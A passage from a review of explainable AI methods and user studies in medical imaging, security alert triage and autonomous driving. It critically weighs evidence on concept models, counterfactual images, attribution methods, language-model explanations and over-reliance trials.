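Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches the second part, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. To test for leakage, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer carry any information about the image or the diagnosis. A model that still predicts the diagnosis well must be using information that the labels did not provide. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a model that learns its concepts without human labels showed strong leakage.

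A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports that regions outside the lesion can drive the scores. Training with rough outlines of the lesions moved the evidence for each concept towards the lesion and improved the diagnoses. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also ties each concept to a place in the image, and reports accuracy similar to that of standard concept models. Faithfulness can differ between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) altered parts of retinal images and found that how well the explanations matched the models' responses depended on both the concept and the model. For one model, the match was best for blood vessels.

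### Trials of concept-based explanations

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested explanations in dermatologists' own terms. Each of the 76 participants diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin, half showing melanomas and half showing harmless moles. They first saw only the software's diagnosis. They later diagnosed the same images with an added explanation that named the visual characteristic the software was most confident about and marked its location.

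The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the shares of melanomas and moles they diagnosed correctly) rose from 79.9 percent with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7 percent with the explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each judged 16 images, so one changed answer moved a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points, and the average gain was just under half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

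The gain was similar in both parts of the study. Among 51 dermatologists whose eye movements the researchers tracked with a webcam, it was 3.2 points and statistically significant. Among 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker, it was 2.3 points and not significant, perhaps because the group was small.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice or a second look may account for part of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors remember few of the medical images they see, but the studies they cite are from radiology. The dermatologists also agreed with the software slightly more often (in 658 of the 753 diagnoses in the eye-tracking analysis, compared with 644 before they saw the explanations), which helps only when the software is right. Most moles in a real clinic are harmless, unlike those in the test.

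The software had one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics, so that it could also learn from images that no dermatologist had annotated. This meant it was not a true concept bottleneck, and rejecting a characteristic would not change the diagnosis. The trial therefore suggests that pointing out named features helps dermatologists, but not that the software based its diagnoses on those features.

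In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier version of the software raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. It showed every characteristic it had predicted, including doubtful ones, and Chanda and colleagues think this may have confused people.

Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study by Bashir and colleagues of software for fetal growth scans, involving 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians rated explanations about anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 percent of cases, and outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4 percent. These ratings do not show whether the explanations improved measurements or helped clinicians notice errors.

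Two prostate MRI studies allow a rough comparison between concept-based explanations and attribution maps. In one, seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately. In the other, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason their results differed.

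### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and bases its output on the matches. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used one to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound. The explanation for an estimate of 30 weeks, for example, is essentially that the scan resembles a training image of a 30-week fetus.

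The comparison with prototypes is part of the model's calculation, an advantage over a heatmap that a separate procedure draws afterwards. But the network measures similarity with its own internal numbers, so two patches may match because of their texture or brightness while a sonographer assumes that the shape of the skull explains the match. Prototypes therefore leave open much the same question as heatmaps, which show where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

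Nine sonographers and one obstetric trainee estimated gestational age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prototypes too. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction. It fell again to 14.3 days with the prototypes, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy its predictions. They do not normally estimate age by eye, so the task represents their usual work poorly.

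Participants reacted very differently, which the averages do not show. With prototypes, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would find them helpful. A hospital therefore could not easily choose in advance which staff should see the explanations.

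The researchers also measured appropriate reliance, which means following the model when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Again, the change was not significant, with a rise from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, although confidence rose slightly but significantly. The study of six clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review found that prototypes can raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

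Software can also show whole cases that resemble the patient's. In a study of 16 clinicians by Cabitza and colleagues, which the review summarizes, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, with the clearest benefit for specialists. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think actively, whereas a heatmap only requires them to look. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone do not test it. Similar cases may also reveal little about the model. If a separate search program picks them, they can be good teaching material and still have no connection with the model's output.

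### Altered images as counterfactuals

A counterfactual for a table might be "the output would change if blood pressure were 20 points lower". For an image, software has to draw a realistic new picture. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, did this for a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained one network to turn pneumonia films into normal ones and another to do the reverse, while two further networks learned to tell generated films from real ones. Training minimizes a sum of penalties:

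$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}}$$

The first penalty applies when a film looks artificial. The second applies when a film that has been converted and then converted back does not match the original, which discourages needless changes. The third applies when a network alters a film that already belongs to the target class. The researchers added the fourth, which applies when the classifier does not change its answer. Without it, the altered films would show how pneumonia films differ from normal ones, whether or not the classifier used those differences. With this penalty, 95 percent of the altered films changed the classifier's answer, compared with 38 percent without it.

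Mertes and colleagues compared these films with two kinds of heatmap, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The 118 participants each saw one type of explanation for 12 films and predicted the classifier's answer for each film. The classifier was wrong on half of the films. Only eight participants had experience in health care.

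The group with altered films predicted the classifier's answers much better than either heatmap group. This may partly be because participants could infer the answer from the films without learning how the classifier decides. If the altered version has clearer lungs, the classifier must have reported pneumonia in the original. The participants' written descriptions are stronger evidence of understanding. Those who had seen altered films more often recognized that the classifier responds to cloudiness in the lungs. A heatmap can mark where the cloudiness is, but it can't show that cloudiness is what the classifier responds to.

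Trust was significantly higher with counterfactuals than with LRP, but not significantly higher than with LIME, so Ud Din and colleagues overstate the result when they write that counterfactuals were significantly better on every measure, including trust. More trust would not obviously have been a benefit anyway, because the classifier was wrong half the time.

### An audit of skin-image classifiers

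Altered images may be more useful to an auditor who examines thousands of them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each original image, their software generated one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against mistaking a flaw introduced by the image generator for a feature the classifier uses.

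Two dermatologists independently described how the images in thousands of pairs differed, without knowing which image the classifier had classified as malignant. For all five classifiers, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion, for example in its texture, brown spots or pinkness. Heatmaps would probably have missed a pink tint, because it covers the whole image.

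DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about colour by shifting the tint of 20,260 real images. One classifier gave pinker images more benign scores and another gave them more malignant scores, as the generated pairs had suggested. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter a diagnosis. Darker surrounding skin was also associated with malignant scores, but the images could not show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone, lighting or both.

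This is some of the best evidence of faithfulness for any method here, because the researchers confirmed one finding with a separate experiment. They could not do the same for most other features, since no tool can reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. How often a feature appeared in the pairs also does not show how much it matters to the classifier, because dermatologists notice some changes more easily than others and may have no words for a pattern that only a classifier uses. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), presents the method as suitable for any specialized medical field.

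Newer image generators can produce more convincing pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step, to add or remove signs of disease in retinal images. Experts judged the results realistic. Realism makes a counterfactual plausible, but its faithfulness depends on which changes move the classifier's score.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

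Rudin argues that an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists. This is most plausible for tabular records, where every column already has a meaning. The second part of the knee model takes ten named features of this kind as input. When Koh and colleagues replaced its small neural network with a simple weighted sum, accuracy stayed about the same. Correcting the features improved the weighted sum less than the neural network, for reasons they could not explain. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting rearrest also matched the accuracy of a far more complicated tool, but that result is weak evidence about hospital records with hundreds of measurements. A hospital would have to compare interpretable and more complex models on its own data.

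For images, the usual compromise is a concept model, which can use a simple step to get from features to diagnosis, although the step from pixels to features stays opaque. The table compares concept models with ordinary networks. The knee and bird results are from concept models whose two steps were trained jointly.

| Task | Measure | With concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | Error in grades | 0.418 | 0.441 |
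| Bird species | Share wrong | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Melanoma, same sources as training | Balanced accuracy | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Melanoma, another clinic | Balanced accuracy | 76.9% | 77.1% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the melanoma differences are within the margin of error. However, the melanoma software does not compute its diagnosis from the concepts, so it avoids the restriction that might reduce accuracy. Joint training also allows the concept scores to carry information beyond the concepts themselves. With independent training, which is stricter, the error was 0.435 on the knees, about equal to the ordinary network's, but 24 percent on the birds. A strict bottleneck can therefore reduce accuracy when the listed features do not determine the answer.

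Koh and colleagues give a mathematical reason why concepts can even help. They consider a simple linear setting with $d$ input measurements and $k$ concepts, and compare how far each model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. With a large training set,

$$\frac{\text{excess error with concepts}}{\text{excess error without}} \leq \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concept labels divided by the variance of the noise in the diagnoses. With 100 measurements, 10 concepts and $r = 0.1$, the ratio is at most 0.18. Concepts help most when there are few of them and experts label them more consistently than the diagnosis. On the knee X-rays, a sequentially trained model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The saving is not free, because someone has to label the features.

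Reviews that compare papers with and without explanations do not show whether explanations affect accuracy. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found slightly better tumour outlines in studies that included explanations, but the difference was not significant. Most of those studies added heatmaps to an already trained network, which cannot change its accuracy.

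### Uncertainty estimates

Unlike an explanation, which describes why a model gave an output, an uncertainty estimate indicates how likely the output is to be wrong. A doctor can act on that estimate without an explanation, for example by ordering another scan or asking a colleague.

A model's score is not always a good estimate of its uncertainty. A pneumonia classifier trained only on adults, for example, might give a child's film a score of 95 percent. Developers could train five versions of the network and compare their scores. If these were 95, 60, 30, 85 and 40 percent, the doctor would have reason to suspect that the film is unlike the training data, which would not be apparent from a single score. Disagreement is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of reliability, because all five networks may have learned the same shortcut.

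A concept that is reliable on average can be wrong for a particular patient because the image is blurred or the disease takes an unusual form (*ReCAP*, 2026). If a diagnosis depends on five concepts that are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right for only 77 percent of patients. *ReCAP* therefore favours basing a diagnosis on as few concepts as possible.

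Clinicians often ask for certainty scores, but researchers have rarely tested them as explanations. Only 2 of the 51 imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review did so. In Rezaeian and colleagues' breast cancer experiment, probabilities barely changed clinicians' accuracy. There is better evidence that a model's confidence is informative. In the three-site study of chest X-ray errors, confidence separated correct findings from false alarms moderately well, while the location of the highlighted area on the heat map mostly did not.

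### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain its diagnosis in the words of a radiology report, such as "pneumonia, because there is haze at the base of the right lung". This is closer to what clinicians ask for than any heatmap, because it names the finding in terms that colleagues share and lets clinicians ask follow-up questions. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, a written report with a box around the finding got the highest ratings.

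The same fluency makes these reasons hard to judge. A model produces text one piece at a time and is trained to produce likely text. If it gives the diagnosis first, the reason may be what a radiologist would typically write about that diagnosis. If it gives the reason first, the text can influence the diagnosis, but so can anything else in the image or the question. In either case, a correct description of the haze would not prove that the haze affected the diagnosis.

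Researchers can test a model's stated reason as they would a heatmap, by changing the input. If the stated reason is haze on an X-ray, they could remove the haze and see whether the diagnosis changes. To look for influences that the reason leaves out, they could add a misleading hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the written reason includes it.

An audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan offers indirect evidence that the reasons medical models give may not reflect how they reach their answers. It examined answers and heatmaps, not written reasons, and found that LLaVA-RAD almost always gave the same answer with or without the image. If such a model cited a shadow on the film as its reason, the shadow is unlikely to have produced the answer. CheXagent did depend on the relevant area in one dataset, so the problem may not apply to every model.

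A doctor may at least notice when a written reason does not match the diagnosis. In one sample from Wagner and Schlippe, the diagnosis was atelectasis but the report described a pneumothorax. A report that matches the diagnosis gives no such warning, even if the model wrote it without using the X-ray.

### The alternatives compared

The table sets the request that each method answers beside the evidence for it.

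| Method | Request it answers | Evidence of faithfulness | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Findings in clinical terms that a doctor can correct | The diagnosis depends on the concept scores, but joint training lets other information through (Margeloiu and colleagues) | Simulated corrections reduced errors (Koh and colleagues) |
| Concepts from a separate output | Findings in clinical terms | None from the design, since the diagnosis does not depend on them | Accuracy rose by 2.8 points among 76 dermatologists (Chanda and colleagues) |
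| Prototypes | Comparison with typical cases | Part of the calculation, but the reason for a match is unclear | No significant gain in accuracy (Nicolson and colleagues) |
| Similar cases | Comparison with earlier patients | Depends on how the software chooses them | Accuracy rose by 2.1 points among 16 clinicians (Ud Din and colleagues) |
| Altered images | What would change the output | A separate experiment confirmed the effect of colour (DeGrave and colleagues) | Mostly non-experts predicted a classifier better (Mertes and colleagues) |
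| Interpretable model for tabular records | How the model reached the output | The model is its own explanation | Rules raised clinicians' trust less than attributions did (Brown and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty estimate | How much weight to give the output | Does not explain the output, so calibration is the relevant test | Probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy (Rezaeian and colleagues) |
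| Written reasons | Reasons in the language of a report | Doubtful for a model that barely uses the image (Sadanandan and Behzadan) | High ratings, but many wrong diagnoses even with a box added (Wagner and Schlippe) |

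## Studies in cybersecurity and autonomous driving

Researchers in computer security and autonomous driving have tried many of the explanation methods used in medicine, often for people who have less time than clinicians to read an explanation. A security analyst may have a few minutes to decide whether an alert is real, and a car has to brake before there is time to tell a passenger why. People in both fields also discover some errors much sooner than hospital staff do.

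### Deciding whether an alert is real

Many large organizations run a security operations centre, where software raises alerts about possible attacks on the organization's computers and analysts decide which ones need action. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who fails twice to log in from an outside address and then succeeds. Within a minute, that address starts sending data to a computer inside the company. The user may have mistyped the password while travelling, or an attacker may have stolen the password. A first-tier analyst dismisses the alert or passes it on. Second-tier analysts investigate further by comparing records from several systems, and third-tier analysts search for hidden attacks and improve the detection rules.

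First-tier analysts have the least time. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day, 62 percent of which get no attention. In the study *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 20 practitioners confirmed that false alarms are very common.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine learning tools. Most cared a great deal about whether the tools were right, and their main complaint was false alarms, although researchers had tended to blame the tools' slow adoption on their opacity. The practitioners did not always find hand-written detection rules easier to understand, especially if the rules were complex or a colleague had written them. Doctors could have the same difficulty with an inherently interpretable model that they had no part in building.

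Mink and colleagues described four kinds of explanation: the most important features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the suspicious file or address. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants thought it would help, though two thought none would be enough. Ten participants wanted to use explanations to check the model, and nine to understand the attack. A confidence score helps only with checking the model, because it contains no information about the attack.

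Like clinicians, some participants asked for next steps, such as which addresses to block. One warned that wrong instructions could make an attack worse, and another said their centre already had approved procedures. Another concern was that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

### Attribution methods on security software

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) applied six attribution methods to four neural networks. Two of the networks detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. Five of the methods are also common in medicine. The sixth, LEMNA, resembles LIME but combines several linear models and was designed for security data.

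The researchers applied a deletion test to each method. They also ran each method several times on the same input and measured how many of the top features stayed the same. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (1 is identical) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
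| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Input gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

An analyst who ran LIME, LEMNA or SHAP twice on the same file and model would see mostly different features each time. These methods rely on randomly altered copies of the input. Warnecke and colleagues used only 500 copies for LIME and LEMNA, although some apps had more than 500,000 features. Using more copies would probably make the explanations more stable but slower to compute. The other three methods have no random step, so their perfect overlap between runs is not evidence that their explanations are correct.

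The methods also disagreed. For the vulnerability detector, each method produced a different list of the ten most important features. Sometimes a method produced no usable explanation. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. Apps are usually malicious because of a few features, so removing random features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, which leaves no change in the output to explain. Warnecke and colleagues estimate that this affects more than 65 percent of the data for one of the Android networks, so an analyst would often be unable to learn why the network had let an app through.

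The explanations were more useful for exposing shortcuts, which the researchers found in all four tasks. The PDF detector, for example, used the number of boxes in US letter size, which has little to do with security. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files and about 6 percent of the harmless ones, so an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. These shortcuts resemble the hospital markers on chest X-rays, but experts can recognize them more easily because the features have names.

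Security software also has to deal with attackers. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, counts them among the people who use explanations. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that change an input so that the model's output stays the same but the explanation shows whatever the attacker wants. These attacks are harder to carry out on apps and program code than on images, because small changes can break a program. Hospitals rarely face such attackers, so an explanation method that is unsafe in security could still be acceptable in radiology.

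### What analysts want now

Analysts still prefer evidence they can act on to an explanation of how the model works. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. When first assessing an alert, interviewees looked for signs of an attack, such as a known malicious address, and for a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned feature scores, and one said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". This fits the FDA's view that people making urgent decisions have little time to review the basis for a recommendation. Rastogi and colleagues expect third-tier analysts, who have more time, to need details of how the model works.

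Participants in the same study were willing to accept outputs from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. They judged explanations by plausibility, so a convincing explanation for a wrong output could easily mislead them.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists practical obstacles to using explanations: poor integration with analysts' tools, formats that do not match security concepts, and delays during live investigations. Developers do not always test their explanations on analysts before presenting them. *PROVEX* (2025), for example, describes a tool meant to increase analysts' trust in intrusion alerts, but leaves user studies and stability measurements to future work.

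Language models can put an explanation into ordinary words, but analysts should not necessarily rely on it. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations. The practitioners valued language models for writing reports and summarizing threat information, but most rejected them for core decisions such as analyzing incidents. In one case, a model kept flagging a company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the company's routine. Practitioners also worried that relying too heavily on the models would lead to missed attacks. Analysts seem to act with similar caution. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and writing, and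 made the decisions themselves.

### Experiments that measured decisions

The explanations people want from machines can be compared with those human experts give. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 security analysts six real alarms from the analysts' own centre and about five minutes for each. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, 11 analysts correctly recognized a false alarm caused by a software developer's normal activity, but only one could explain it.

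The standard was fairly strict, since an answer such as "this is suspicious" did not count. Some correct decisions may have been guesses, because there were only two options and four of the six alarms were false. Still, the result supports Hatherley and colleagues' argument that experts often cannot say exactly how they reach a judgement. It also shows why an analyst's explanation would be a poor reference for testing whether a model's explanation is right.

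Two small experiments had encouraging results but did not isolate the effect of explanations. One of them, *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), tested an assistant that selects relevant information about an alert and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. With the assistant, 13 non-experts classified alerts 21.1 percent more accurately and in 24 percent less time. The improvement could have come from the choice of information, the SHAP values or both.

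*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Accuracy was 65 percent with a display of the model's confidence, 71 percent with a written reason, 78 percent with counterfactuals, and 82 percent with a confidence display and an optional written reason. Participants averaged 17 to 21 seconds per alert. Some novices accepted written reasons uncritically.

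Every participant in this experiment was given explanations, so the results cannot show whether explanations are better than none. Each participant judged only four alerts per explanation style, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI recommendations. Rajhans interprets higher scores on a trust questionnaire as better calibrated trust, but they show only that participants trusted the system more.

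### A randomized trial with phishing emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did separate right and wrong recommendations. The trial tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a file with a short written reason. A control group of 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know about the agent.

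The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and supplied plausible reasons for the reversed verdicts. For instance, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The table gives the percentage of emails that analysts judged correctly.

| Agent's verdict | With verdict and reason | Control group |
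|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88 | 82 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46 | 52 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86 | 65 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54 | 83 |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. Similarly, the model helped the neurosurgeons who read brain scans with it when it was right and harmed their performance when it was wrong. The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, though, because Bono had told them that 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was also true of the emails they saw.

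The trial cannot show how much the written reasons contributed to these mistakes, because the same group had access to both verdicts and reasons, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened the file. A fourth group with verdicts but no reasons would have made it possible to measure this.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. With the agent at its original accuracy, analysts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group, and 83 percent of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails.

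If the agent is less accurate, analysts following this policy miss phishing emails they could have caught. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 phishing emails. Analysts confirm 88 percent of those, or about 70. If they also reviewed the 20 that the agent wrongly cleared, they would miss 46 percent of those but catch about 11 more. A hospital would face a similar choice in deciding whether radiologists should stop reading films that a program has classified as normal.

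### Attention maps and written reasons in cars

A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know why it has stopped. An engineer needs to know what the software responds to over thousands of drives, and an accident investigator has to find out what happened in the seconds before one collision. The investigator can spend months on this, but the passenger needs an answer almost immediately.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to turn camera images into steering angles. They overlaid the network's attention weights on the video as a heatmap, but found that some of the highlighted regions did not influence the steering. They added a causal filter, which covers each highlighted region and keeps it on the map only if the steering output changes. This applies the idea of occlusion to the regions that attention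 picked out. They tested the method on 16 hours of driving and found that training with attention did not make the steering worse.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) adds written explanations to a driving system. One part of the system controls the car, and another writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is driving forward because traffic is moving freely. Training encourages the writing part to attend to the same image regions as the controlling part. The researchers compared the system's sentences with explanations that people had written.

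A match with human explanations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the model decides. Shared attention makes it more likely that the sentence is connected to the driving, but the controller and the sentence generator could still use different features of the same region. If both attend to a junction, the controller might respond to the brake lights of the car ahead while the sentence mentions a red traffic light. The 2018 study left causal filtering to future work, so it did not establish that the stated reasons caused the car's actions.

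Newer driving models can use one language model both to plan the car's movements and to state the reasons for them. This removes the need for a separate model to write the explanation, but the language model could still state a reason that had no effect on its plan. Engineers can test for this by changing the input, as with written reasons in medicine. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian from the recording and see whether the model still brakes.

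### What vehicle rules require

The United Nations rules on automated driving rely on safety evidence and recorded data. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that they also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road, and a data storage system in each vehicle.

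None of these requirements obliges the software to explain its individual decisions. When the forum discussed the drafts in March 2026, Japan's representative said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The forum also prepared a global technical regulation, which countries would have to implement through their own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

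The data storage system resembles an aircraft's flight recorder. According to a description of the requirements on GlobalAutoRegs, it must record when someone switched the automated driving system on or off, when the car left the conditions it was designed for, and when it began a fallback response, such as a safe stop. Around the time of a collision, it also stores the car's movements and sensor data. A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a collision.

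CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, argues in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise costs. In May 2026, a working group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A log can show that a pedestrian was visible for two seconds and that the car did not brake, but not why the software failed to respond. An engineer with the right software version and enough sensor data could replay the scene, changing one thing at a time to find out what makes the car brake. Images and a few measurements may not be enough for an exact replay, so the suppliers' concern about cost has to be weighed against the risk that investigators could not run this test.

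### How medicine compares

People in all three fields use explanations for different tasks, some of which have better solutions. The times in the table are rough estimates, and the last column is partly a judgement.

| Person | Time available | Task | Possible alternative to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier analyst | Seconds to minutes | Dismiss an alert or pass it on | Direct evidence, such as a screenshot of the page behind a link |
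| Passenger | Seconds | Understand why the car stopped | A short status message |
| Radiologist | Minutes | Check one diagnosis | A second reading or another scan |
| Developer in any of the fields | Days to weeks | Find shortcuts and other faults | Tests with altered inputs |
| Accident investigator | Weeks to months | Find the cause of a collision | Recorded data and replays |

Attribution methods fail in similar ways in cybersecurity, autonomous driving and medicine. Different methods give conflicting lists of features for the same malware, just as they gave intensive-care clinicians conflicting reasons for the same alarm. Attention maps in driving models mark regions that do not affect the steering, and MedGemma's attention maps were mostly unrelated to the parts of an X-ray that affected its answers. In each field, researchers found these failures by removing features or regions and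 measuring how the output changed.

The strongest argument for explanations in security is that an analyst can often check them. If the stated reason is that a link leads to a fake login page, the analyst can look at a screenshot. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A radiologist can look again at a shadow that a heatmap marks, but deciding whether it is pneumonia may be as hard as the original diagnosis. Analysts may also over-rely on AI when checking is easy. Those in Bono's trial had screenshots of the linked pages and still accepted many of the agent's wrong verdicts.

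*Trusting the Tool* also lists having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation as a way to reduce over-reliance. This may not be enough in medicine, because the neurosurgeons answered first and some still replaced correct answers with the model's wrong ones.

Fast feedback weakens the case for explaining every output, because users and developers can learn directly how often a system is wrong. A security analyst may confirm within minutes that an alert came from a scheduled backup, while a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy or follow-up scan. Some mistakes in security are also easy to undo, unlike an unnecessary operation. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

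This feedback is uneven, though. Analysts who investigate a false alarm soon learn that it was false, but an attack the software missed may stay hidden, like a cancer that both a program and a radiologist overlooked. In driving, a collision is obvious but a near miss may leave no trace, and the UN working group on data recording was still discussing how to define near misses in March 2026. Explanations also offer little help with such errors, because an alert that never appears has no explanation. Finding them takes deliberate checks, such as expert review of a random sample of the cases the software cleared.

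Hospitals could record and replay model decisions, as is done in autonomous driving. This should be easier in radiology, because the full input is often a single film or scan that the hospital already stores. If the hospital also kept the model version, its output and the doctor's decision, an investigator could rerun the same model after a misdiagnosis and cover a suspicious marker in the image to see whether the score changed. This would show whether the marker affected the score better than the heatmap the doctor saw at the time, but it would come too late to help with the original decision.
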